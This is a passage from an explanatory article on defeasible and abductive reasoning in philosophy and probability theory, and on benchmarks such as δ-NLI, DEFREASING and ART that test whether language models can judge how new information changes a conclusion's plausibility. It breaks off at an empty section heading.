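# Defeasible and abductive reasoning in language models: can they judge when a conclusion becomes more or less plausible?

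## What are defeasible and abductive reasoning, and what does it mean to judge plausibility?

Defeasible reasoning draws conclusions that are reasonable given present information but that further information can weaken or overturn. Abductive reasoning, or abduction, infers a hypothesis that would explain a set of observations. People use both every day. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety flies, and someone who finds the streets wet in the morning assumes that it rained overnight. A little more information could make either conclusion unreasonable. Aristotle observed that practical life relies on generalizations that hold only "for the most part". Computer scientists began studying the subject in the late 1960s, when they tried to give machines common sense and found that ordinary logic could not accommodate exceptions.

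Researchers now test language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) on both kinds of reasoning. The models must judge plausibility, which means judging how likely a conclusion is given the available information, and whether a new fact makes it more or less likely. Researchers call the starting information the premise, the conclusion the hypothesis, and the new fact the update. An update that makes the hypothesis more likely is a strengthener, and one that makes it less likely is a weakener.

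### Conclusions that new information can cancel

In a valid deductive argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If all birds have feathers and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety has feathers, and adding premises cannot change that. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Defeasible inference is non-monotonic. In the stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, we infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, then withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Both original premises are still true. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this to distinguish the two kinds of argument, since we can rationally give up a defeasible conclusion while keeping all of its premises, but cannot rationally give up a deductive conclusion without also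 giving up a premise.

"Birds fly" is a default, a rule that holds unless one knows of an exception. It is also what linguists call a generic, a general statement that, unlike "all birds fly," tolerates exceptions. The computer scientist Ray Reiter formalized defaults in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a rule in his default logic has three parts: a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. Anyone who accepts the prerequisite may accept the consequent if the justification is consistent with everything else they accept, including conclusions drawn from other defaults. In the most common form, the justification and the consequent are the same statement. The rule for Tweety is then: if Tweety is a bird, and nothing we accept rules out that Tweety flies, we may conclude that Tweety flies. Once we learn that Tweety cannot fly, the consistency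 check fails and we can no longer use the rule to draw that conclusion.

Two defaults can also collide. Suppose that "penguins do not fly" is itself only a rule of thumb. Tweety the penguin then meets the prerequisites of both rules, and Reiter's logic permits two incompatible sets of conclusions, depending on which rule one applies. The usual remedy is the specificity principle, according to which the rule about the narrower class wins. Reiter's system does not contain that principle, and the philosopher John Horty later added priorities among defaults to supply it. Specificity does not settle every conflict either. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican; Quakers are by and large pacifists, Republicans by and large are not, and neither group is a part of the other. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous one treats both answers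 as defensible. (Formal rule benchmarks for language models use conflicts and exceptions of this sort.)

A defeater is information that blocks a defeasible inference. Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to deny the conclusion. If we have seen a number of white swans and concluded that all swans are white, a report from Herbert, an ornithologist, that some are not is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If Simon, whom we regard as very reliable, then warns us that Herbert is incompetent, we lose our reason for believing Herbert, though he might still be right by accident. The warning is not evidence about the color of swans, but because it defeats Herbert's report, we can again conclude from the swans we saw that all swans are white.

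The swan case matters for testing because Simon's remark is wholly negative in tone, yet it makes the original hypothesis more plausible than it was just before. A reader who merely matched critical words to falling plausibility would wrongly judge that the hypothesis had become less plausible. Reiter's logic in its original form also cannot express this case, because it has no way to represent an undercutting defeater.

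### Inference to an explanation

The term "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces his pattern for it, which is roughly this: we observe something surprising; if a certain hypothesis were true, the observation would not be surprising; so we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that these two claims are hard to reconcile. The hypothesis already appears in the pattern's second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. The pattern arguably describes the decision to take a hypothesis seriously, but it does not explain where the hypothesis came from.

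Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, a phrase Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his definition, in which one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other would. Unlike Peirce's version, Harman's compares hypotheses, and it concludes that the best one is true, whereas Peirce concluded only that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis is true.

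An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) shows how the inference works and how it fails. Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, but someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they made up, so we conclude that they are friends again. Then we learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. We still believe that they had the row and went jogging, but reconciliation is no longer clearly the best explanation for the jogging. Abduction is therefore non-monotonic too. An explanation is the best only relative to the evidence so far and the alternatives considered, and a new fact can make another explanation more plausible.

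Writing a hypothesis and choosing among supplied ones are different abilities, which research on language models tests with generation tasks and selection tasks respectively. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, treats the two as successive stages of one process. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), another survey, follows Peirce more closely. In its account, abduction forms hypotheses, deduction draws predictions from them, and induction checks the predictions, adjusts confidence and picks the most convincing candidate. The same multiple-choice test therefore counts as abduction in the first survey and induction in the second. Definitions of "defeasible" also vary. He and Chen use it to cover both abduction and induction, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that recent work tends to reserve it for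 reasoning from rules with exceptions, a restriction it calls somewhat artificial. The wider sense is more useful here because the Tweety and Tim examples involve the same problem of revising a conclusion.

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the explanation selected as best may be only the best of a bad lot, because nobody has thought of the true one. Peter Lipton answered that the selected explanation must also be good enough in its own right, although there is no settled criterion for that. Theo Kuipers preferred to infer only that a hypothesis which explains the evidence better than its rivals is closer to the truth than they are. Most selection tasks avoid the difficulty because their designers have marked one of the options as correct. A model that does well on them has shown that it can rank the options it is given, but not that it would notice if all of them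 were poor.

### Plausibility in numbers

Probability theory offers a precise account of how a new fact should change the plausibility of a hypothesis. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, then says:

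new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

If we know only that a glass fell from a table, the odds that it broke might be 4 to 1. Then we learn that it landed on a pile of laundry. In 1,000 such falls from the table, 800 glasses would break and 200 would survive. If 8 of the broken glasses (1%) and 40 of the survivors (20%) landed on laundry, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. Multiplying the old odds of 4 by 0.05 gives new odds of 0.2, or 1 to 5, so the probability that the glass broke drops from 0.80 to about 0.17. Counting gives the same answer, since 8 of the 48 glasses that landed on laundry broke.

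Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and in *Weight of Evidence* the statistician I. J. Good adds it to the initial log-odds to get the final log-odds. The usual unit is the deciban, and a value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm. In the glass example, the initial log-odds are about +6 decibans and the laundry contributes about −13, so the final log-odds are −7. Good, who was Alan Turing's statistical assistant, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing named the unit during the war, for codebreaking work that used sheets printed in the town of Banbury. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. For a language model, researchers can measure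 the weight an update carries as the change in the model's log-odds for the hypothesis.

Weights add up when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Otherwise, we have to weigh each new piece given the earlier ones. For example, hearing from a second witness that the glass landed on laundry should not subtract another 13 decibans.

Evidence can make a hypothesis more plausible without making it plausible, a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 5% chance that a car's fuel pump is faulty, then hears a noise that is four times as probable with a faulty pump as with a sound one. The odds of a fault rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 17%. The noise is a strengthener, worth 6 decibans, but the pump is still probably fine. The probability of the broken glass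 fell steeply to almost the same level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same pattern in American mortality in the year 2000. A randomly chosen American had a probability of about 0.009 of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by roughly ten, but the probability is still only about 0.08. The entry distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how much a fact changes the probability of a hypothesis, from total evidence, which is how probable the hypothesis is given everything known. Confusing the two leads to the base-rate fallacy, in which a striking piece of evidence makes people forget how improbable the hypothesis was to begin with.

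Bayes' rule has no term for explanation, but it can account for the example of Tim and Harry. Seeing them jog together supports the conclusion that they have reconciled, because people who have fallen out for good seldom jog together. If they have unfinished business, they are much more likely to jog together even while still estranged, so the likelihood ratio moves toward 1 and most of that support disappears. The unfinished business works like one of Pollock's undercutting defeaters.

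Philosophers disagree about whether explanatory merit should count for anything beyond this. Van Fraassen argued that a rule giving extra weight to good explanations either agrees with Bayes' rule, and is redundant, or departs from it, and exposes whoever follows it to a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Defenders of abduction reply that such a rule might still reach the truth faster on average, which could be worth the risk. Lipton proposed that explanatory considerations help set the initial probabilities, which Bayes' rule needs but cannot provide. The evidence about people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, is mixed. Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that explanatory considerations pull people's probability judgments away from strictly Bayesian ones, and that participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. Tania Lombrozo found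 that people sometimes grossly overrate simple explanations. A language model that departs from the Bayesian probability has therefore not necessarily reasoned badly, but anyone defending the departure would have to show what it gains.

### Accounts that do without probabilities

Much of the theory of defeasible reasoning contains no probabilities and does not reduce to calculations like the one for the glass. Reiter's defaults are one example. Another is the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. It ranks beliefs by how firmly they are entrenched and, when new information contradicts them, keeps the most entrenched ones that are consistent with it. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation uses arguments and attacks between them. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack one another and the set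 counterattacks every argument that attacks a member.

These theories disagree about important cases. In the standard theory of belief revision, information that is consistent with one's beliefs never removes any of them, but Pollock's work suggests otherwise. For example, if a wall looks gray, we believe that it is gray. If we then learn that the light is dim, we should become less sure. Yet the dim light is consistent with our belief, since a gray wall would look gray in dim light too.

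There are also reasons to think that accepting a conclusion differs from assigning it a high probability. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. But anyone who concluded that each ticket will lose would have to conclude that no ticket will win, though they know one will. Pollock's solution is to grant that each ticket is extremely unlikely to win, but not to accept that any particular ticket will lose. A default such as "birds fly" may not report a frequency either. Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier have argued that this generic statement could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly.

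The two traditions agree when probabilities are very close to 1. Ernest Adams built a logic in which "birds fly" means that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is as close to 1 as one likes. Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor noticed that its axioms match those of a major family of non-monotonic logics. This result concerns near-certainties, so it doesn't apply to a conclusion with a probability of 0.80, such as that a glass has broken.

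### What a competent judge has to get right

To judge plausibility well, a person or machine must recognize whether new information makes a conclusion more or less plausible, estimate the size of the change, ignore irrelevant information, and reach a verdict that fits the change. Only estimating the size strictly requires numbers, and the other three tasks also make sense on a non-probabilistic account.

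Judging direction means telling strengtheners from weakeners, which is mainly what the δ-NLI dataset tests. In Bayesian terms, the judge must decide whether the update is more probable if the hypothesis is true or if it is false. The answer depends on both the update and the hypothesis, so the laundry that counts against "the glass broke" counts equally in favor of "the glass is in one piece". It is therefore a contradiction to call the laundry a weakener of both.

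The size of an update is harder to assess, partly because the obvious measure is misleading. Good objected to measuring the force of evidence by subtracting the probability before from the probability after. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and moving from 3/4 to 1 both add a quarter, but the second move ends in certainty, which no finite weight of evidence can produce. The weight of evidence avoids this problem. It also separates the force of an update from the starting point, so a judge who began with the wrong odds for the glass can still give the laundry its correct weight of −13 decibans.

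Indifference to irrelevant information means leaving the odds unchanged when the likelihood ratio is 1. Learning that the glass was a wedding present, for example, should not change our estimate of whether it broke. This looks trivial but has been hard to formalize. In Adams's logic, we can no longer conclude that Tweety the bird flies once we add the fact that Nemo is a whale, because the premises don't guarantee that this fact is irrelevant to Tweety. Later systems fixed this problem, but judging relevance still requires knowledge of how the world works. Learning that a bird cannot fly is a reason to doubt that it has strong forelimb muscles but hardly a reason to doubt that it lays eggs, and we cannot tell this from the form of the sentences alone.

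The verdict, finally, is the conclusion the judge is prepared to stand by, and it must agree with the updated odds. Once the judge learns about the laundry, "it probably broke" must change to "it probably did not". After the noise in the engine, the judge should still conclude that "the pump is probably fine", but with less confidence. The same weakener can lead to different verdicts depending on the starting odds. If the odds that the glass broke had been 999 to 1, the laundry would have lowered them to about 50 to 1, a probability of 98%, and the original conclusion would stand. The right action, as Good remarks, depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. For example, a 17% chance of broken glass is reason enough to look before reaching into the laundry.

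## How do tests ask whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion?

Much of the research on whether models can tell if new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion uses one dataset, δ-NLI (pronounced "delta-NLI"), which Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues introduced in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020). In natural language inference (NLI), an older task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. δ-NLI adds a new piece of information, called an update, and the model must decide whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. The example of the glass that landed on a pile of laundry comes from this paper.

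The paper defines strengtheners and weakeners by how a person would most likely react to an update, which must be consistent with the premise. The correct answers are therefore based on human opinion, not a calculation with Bayes' rule, and are only as reliable as the people who supplied them.

### How crowdworkers wrote the updates

The hypotheses come from three existing datasets. SNLI contains 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are image captions. Rudinger and colleagues took about 10,000 of these, nearly all with a premise that neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, so that new information could make the hypothesis either more or less likely. Another 24,000 pairs come from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. In one, the premise is that someone has a pool party and the hypothesis is that they wanted to spend time with friends. The remaining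 10,000 hypotheses are statements of social norms from Social-Chem-101, such as "You should help your family with funeral expenses", and have no premise.

One SNLI item has the premise "Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills" and the hypothesis "The men are farmers." Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, screened with a paid test, each wrote one sentence to make the hypothesis more likely and one to make it less likely. Their strengtheners were that the men are holding pitchforks, that they are facing their granary, and that the dog is a sheep dog. Their weakeners were that the men are wearing backpacks, that one is using binoculars, and that they are studying a tour map. The men could still be farmers given any of these weakeners, but hikers are more likely than farmers to stand in a field with a tour map, so the likelihood ratio for the map is below 1.

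Workers could not contradict the premise, repeat or rephrase either sentence, or simply negate the hypothesis. For the social norms, they completed the phrases "especially if" and "unless" instead. One weakener for the norm about funeral expenses is that you cannot afford to help. The finished dataset holds about 231,000 updates, split almost evenly between strengtheners and weakeners.

Three workers then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", with "neutral" in the middle. Rudinger and colleagues measured the workers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.62 for the SNLI part, 0.67 for ATOMIC and 0.69 for the norms, which is well above chance but far from perfect. Weakeners were harder to recognize than strengtheners. In the SNLI part, raters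 recognized 89.7% of the intended strengtheners but only 77.2% of the intended weakeners. They mistook 8.9% of the weakeners for strengtheners and reached no agreement on another 12.9%.

### Scores from RoBERTa to GPT-4o

In the main task, a model reads the premise, hypothesis and update and answers "strengthener" or "weakener". Guessing gets about half the items right. In 2020, Rudinger and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the dataset and tested it on unseen items. It scored 81.6% on the SNLI part, against 83.6% for people. It roughly tied with people on ATOMIC (78.3% against 78.2%) and trailed them slightly on the norms (86.2% against 87.6%).

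The human figures are close to the average rates at which raters recognized the intended type, so items on which the raters disagreed or chose "neutral" appear to count as errors. RoBERTa had to choose one of the two types. A model that scores above 83.6% therefore would not necessarily outperform a person who takes the same two-way test.

Since the two-way task looked nearly solved, the paper concentrated on a harder one, in which the model must write a strengthener or weakener itself. For the SNLI part, human raters accepted 83% of the updates written by people, 64% of those by the largest GPT-2 model, and 38% of those by BART, another model of that generation. For more than 96% of the inputs, BART listed at least one sentence among both its top five strengtheners and its top five weakeners, though no fact can make the same hypothesis both more and less likely. GPT-2 did this for between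 a third and a half of the inputs. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) extends the writing task to contradictory statements, for which the model must supply a context that reconciles them.

Later models have scored well above RoBERTa on the two-way task. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) gave several models ten solved examples each and tested them on the SNLI part. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 80.1%, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.0%, and the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.6%. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model that they trained on the dataset, reached 91.1%. Some of its accuracy may come from patterns in the crowdworkers' wording, and even the original RoBERTa lost little accuracy when it could not see the premise.

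### What a two-way label leaves out

The labels "strengthener" and "weakener" don't show how much more or less plausible a conclusion becomes. The researchers' raters distinguished "weakens a lot" from smaller effects, but the classification task discards that distinction. A model gets the item right whether it lowers its estimate that the men are farmers by one point or by sixty.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used δ-NLI's SNLI items to measure these changes in newer models. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of a hypothesis given the premise alone, the premise with a strengthener, and the premise with a weakener. The table shows how often the estimate moved in the labeled direction, moved the other way or stayed the same. The last column gives the average movement in the labeled direction, in percentage points.

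| Model | Labeled direction | Opposite direction | No change | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 85% | 5% | 10% | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 8% | 8% | 22.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83% | 9% | 8% | 25.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 16% | 9% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 15% | 20% | 18.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 55% | 16% | 29% | 20.0 |

These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4o's 92.6%, because GPT-4o had to choose between two labels and could not answer "no change". A model whose first estimate is 100% also cannot raise it after reading a strengthener. Among the estimates that changed, about 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and about 94% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's moved in the right direction. None of the models in the table is its maker's strongest.

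Some of the small models' reversals are probably noise. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B the same question twice, the two answers differed by 9.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 adjusted their probabilities in the right direction equally often, but Gemini's adjustments were about six points larger. Nobody has collected human probabilities for these items before and after the update, so we cannot tell which model was closer to the truth. Jhang does not claim that any model reacts too much or too little.

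The two-way label also doesn't test whether a model can recognize irrelevant information. Crowdworkers tried to write sentences that would change the likelihood of the hypothesis, and raters judged at most 2% of these neutral in any part of the dataset. A model can therefore get a perfect score without recognizing, for example, that the glass being a wedding present doesn't affect whether it broke.

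A label of "strengthens" or "weakens" does not determine how plausible the hypothesis is after the new information. That also depends on its initial plausibility, which the two-way task does not measure.

### Conclusions drawn from generics

A test by Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, adds the missing answer, "it has no impact". Its items, unlike those of δ-NLI, come from a computer program that applies fixed patterns to generics about animals. One item begins with the premises "Cats sleep in trees" and "A Wumox is a cat", and its conclusion is "Wumoxes sleep in trees." The Wumox is an invented animal, so a model cannot look up the answer in what it knows about animals. The model then reads some additional information and judges whether the conclusion has become more likely, less likely or neither. There are five patterns:

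| Additional information | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | More likely |
| Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | More likely |
| Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | Less likely |
| Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | No impact |
| Cats sleep in beds. | No impact |

In the cheetah item, we should still draw the conclusion, but with less confidence, because cheetahs do not refute the generic "cats sleep in trees" and the Wumox may well be a more typical cat. In another version of the item, the Wumox is itself a cheetah, so by the specificity principle we should withdraw the conclusion altogether. The correct answer to both versions is "less likely", so this test does not distinguish a weakened conclusion from an overturned one either.

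Allaway and McKeown built about 95,000 items from 8,726 generics and tested twelve models. Nine were open models, mostly small ones such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tested the other three, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, in versions from June 2023 to May 2024, on a subset built from 200 generics. The main score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the three answers equal weight, no matter how rare it is. The best model, Llama 3 8B, scored only 0.64.

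Llama 3 8B got 89% of all items right, but it almost never recognized irrelevant information. It got 2% right on items about other properties, such as the one about beds, and practically none right on the items about dogs. Its overall accuracy was high because most items strengthen or weaken the conclusion. GPT-4o recognized irrelevant information at least 94% of the time and weakeners about 99%. But it called nearly all the strengtheners irrelevant and got under 1% right on items like the leopard one. Its macro-F1 was 0.40.

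Two language researchers answered 390 of the items to provide a human comparison. On the leopard pattern, they agreed with the official answer 80% to 100% of the time, so GPT-4o did depart from human judgment there. One could still defend its answer, since anyone who already accepts that cats sleep in trees might think that leopards add nothing. The official answer for the koala pattern relies on a psychological finding that people consider an argument stronger when its evidence is more diverse. But when the non-cat in the item also had an invented name, both researchers always answered that it had no impact, as GPT-4o nearly always did. After Allaway and McKeown changed the official answer for those items and rescored the models, the best macro-F1 rose only to 0.70.

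Allaway and McKeown also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), even when the prompt told the model to think step by step. The scores therefore show how models from 2023 and 2024 performed with almost no space to write out their reasoning. Models that write out long chains of thought might do considerably better.

### Judging a hypothesis part by part

A hypothesis often makes several claims, and an update may affect the likelihood of each differently. In one δ-NLI item, a man stands with a mallet and chisel next to his abstract sculpture, and the hypothesis is that he is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. The update is that he has just struck the granite for the first time. This makes it less likely that he is trying to finish, slightly more likely that he is working on a sculpture, and no more or less likely that the sculpture is for a church, so on balance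 the update weakens the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger used such items to check whether a model's judgments about the parts of a hypothesis are consistent with its judgment about the whole. They had Llama 3 8B split each hypothesis into atomic propositions, or atoms, which are single facts that should follow from it, and discarded those that did not follow or that the premise already settled. One of the two researchers labeled the effect of each update on each atom, from −2 for "strongly weakens" through 0 for "no effect" to +2 for "strongly strengthens". An outside annotator who labeled a sample of 100 largely agreed.

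In ordinary natural language inference, a premise that entails a hypothesis must also entail every atom of that hypothesis, and a premise that contradicts it must contradict at least one atom. Srikanth and Rudinger tested six models on 1,000 SNLI items and found that the models' answers followed these rules between 74% (GPT-3.5) and 88% (GPT-4o) of the time. Consistency was lower on items where the model got the overall answer wrong, at 41% for Llama 3 8B and 75% for GPT-4o.

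Defeasible inference has no such strict rules, because a strong effect on one atom can outweigh weak effects on others. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on full items with accuracy on atoms. GPT-4o was right on 92.6% of full items but only 77.2% of atoms. This gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the atom task has a third possible answer, "no effect". Updates also often affect an atom only slightly, while several small effects can add up to an obvious effect on the full hypothesis.

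A fairer comparison uses what the paper calls critical atoms, those on which the update has the strongest effect in the direction of the overall label. For the update about the chisel, the critical atom is that the man is trying to finish. GPT-4o judged 83.5% of critical atoms correctly. When it judged them correctly, it was right about the full hypothesis 96.5% of the time. When it misjudged them, it was still right 75.5% of the time, while Llama 3 8B in the same situation was right only 46% of the time, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o may sometimes have relied on the other atoms, or cautiously answered "no effect" for a critical atom whose direction it could have guessed. But a right answer about the full hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the model understood the critical atom.

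Srikanth and Rudinger also grouped items that depend on the same fact. Two such items are about whether some people are tall. One update says that they can easily touch the top of a train, and the other says that their long legs step across several logs at once. All the models judged the train update correctly, but several got the logs update wrong. Across the dataset, GPT-4o had an 88.7% chance of getting two items in the same group both right or both wrong. Its accuracy alone would put that figure at about 86% if its errors fell at random.

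### When people disagree about the label

These scores are calculated as if every official label were correct. Jhang checked 20 δ-NLI updates without looking at their labels and agreed with 17 of the labels. Of the other three updates, two seemed to have no effect and one seemed to have the opposite effect from its label. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the moderate agreement among the original raters. Once models score above 90%, some of their remaining "errors" may be reasonable readings, and a higher score could partly reflect better guesses about what the crowdworker intended.

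Researchers know more about disagreement in ordinary natural language inference, thanks to a dataset called ChaosNLI. To build it, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 human labels for each of more than 4,500 items from SNLI, a similar dataset called MNLI, and a test of abductive reasoning (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, 2020). The best models of that time were right on nearly all the items that people agreed on, but did little better than guessing on the most disputed ones.

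In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six newer models on these items, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. The most common answer among the 100 people differed from the official label on 32% of the MNLI items, 25% of the SNLI items and 11% of the abductive ones. One MNLI premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and its hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Of the 100 people, 48 thought the hypothesis followed from the premise, 40 thought it contradicted the premise, and 12 thought it did neither. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI items that the largest model got wrong according to the official labels, and found some ambiguity in every one.

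They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the share of people who chose each answer. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1. Larger models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, and two models that the researchers trained themselves came steadily closer during training. But every model was much further from the human distribution than two groups of people were from each other. All six were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

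It is also unclear how closely a model's probabilities should match the human shares. If 60 people in 100 consider binoculars a weakener and 40 see no effect, that does not mean any of them is 60% sure. A model that gives 60% to "weakener" might be predicting how people would vote or reflecting its own uncertainty. Madaan and colleagues themselves question whether a model should side with the majority when people are deeply divided.

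### Asking for degrees of plausibility

Researchers can ask people to rate how likely a hypothesis is with a number. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) introduced this approach for sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Two or three people rated each pair with a slider between 0 and 1, and the dataset records their average. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) combined these ratings with δ-NLI. It trained a model to estimate the probabilities, then used the strengtheners and weakeners to check whether the model's estimates were in the right order.

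A rating scale preserves differences in plausibility that a two-way label loses. For *STRIVE* (2026), eight people rated 120 sentences from 1 ("clearly plausible") to 4 ("clearly implausible"). The sentences came in four versions designed to differ in plausibility, and the versions' average ratings were 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. For a supplementary analysis, *STRIVE* merged ratings of 1 and 2 into "plausible" and ratings of 3 and 4 into "implausible". This separates the two middle versions, whose average ratings differ by 0.69, but groups the third version with the fourth, whose average ratings differ by 1.28.

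Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected many more ratings per item. For each of 210 inferences, such as from a drought to dead crops or to contaminated water, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the conclusion was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were very stable. When 30 new people rated a sample of 30 items, their averages correlated with the original ones at 0.98. People agreed most about inferences they found very likely or very unlikely, and no item had close agreement on a rating near the middle of the scale.

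The researchers then put each question 30 times to eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models gave ratings similar to people's at the ends of the scale but rarely used the middle, though GPT-5 avoided it less than the others. A model's answers to a given question also almost never varied as much as different people's answers. This is not very surprising, since 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like answers from 30 people. Avoiding the middle is a more serious failing, because the new group of human raters reproduced the original middling ratings.

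Such ratings also depend on what raters have just read. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and models rated possible answers to questions on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely". They saw some answers alone and others with model-written arguments for the answer, against it, or both. The arguments swayed both people's and models' ratings. Someone who has just read a good reason to doubt an answer may therefore rate it lower than someone who hasn't thought of that reason, even if both know the same facts about the situation.

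## How do tests ask for the best explanation, and how well do models find it?

In δ-NLI, the model receives a hypothesis and judges whether new information makes it more or less likely. In a test of abductive reasoning, the model receives observations and has to find the hypothesis that best explains them, either by choosing from a list or by writing its own. Models now score well when they choose among short everyday explanations. They score much lower when they write their own, but those scores are harder to interpret because most observations have more than one good explanation.

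### Choosing and writing in ART

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced ART, a dataset of about 20,000 very short stories with the middle missing. The model reads an earlier and a later observation and chooses which of two hypotheses more plausibly connects them. In one item, Carl goes to a store, desperate for flour tortillas for a recipe, and later leaves very frustrated. The correct hypothesis is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones, and the incorrect one is that the cashier was rude.

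The paper defines the most plausible hypothesis with Bayes' rule. If h is a hypothesis and O₁ and O₂ are the earlier and later observations, then:

P(h | O₁, O₂) is proportional to P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

A good hypothesis is likely given the first observation and makes the second observation likely. Suppose that a rude cashier and a lack of flour tortillas each had a 5% chance of happening on Carl's trip. Carl would leave frustrated perhaps 80% of the time if there were no tortillas, but only 20% of the time if the cashier were rude. The missing tortillas are then four times as plausible as the rude cashier. If we ignore why Carl came, the answer reverses. A rude cashier would still frustrate 20% of shoppers, but a lack of flour tortillas might frustrate only 1%, since few shoppers want them. A model therefore has to consider both observations together, because matching each hypothesis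 to one observation at a time can give the wrong answer.

The observations come from the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories. Crowdworkers wrote plausible hypotheses, and others changed up to five words to make implausible ones. An algorithm then kept the pairs that were hard for BERT, a language model of the time, to tell apart. This step was meant to remove giveaway patterns in the wording, and it lowered BERT's accuracy from 88% to 68.9%, the best model score in the original paper. Human accuracy was 91.4%, based on the majority vote of three workers per item.

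In a companion task, the model reads the two observations and writes the hypothesis itself. Crowdworkers judged that 96% of human-written hypotheses explained the observations, but only 45% of those from the best model, a version of GPT-2. The human-written hypotheses scored only 8 out of 100 on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches the wording of reference answers, so good explanations of the same events can share very little wording.

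### Why writing scores are lower

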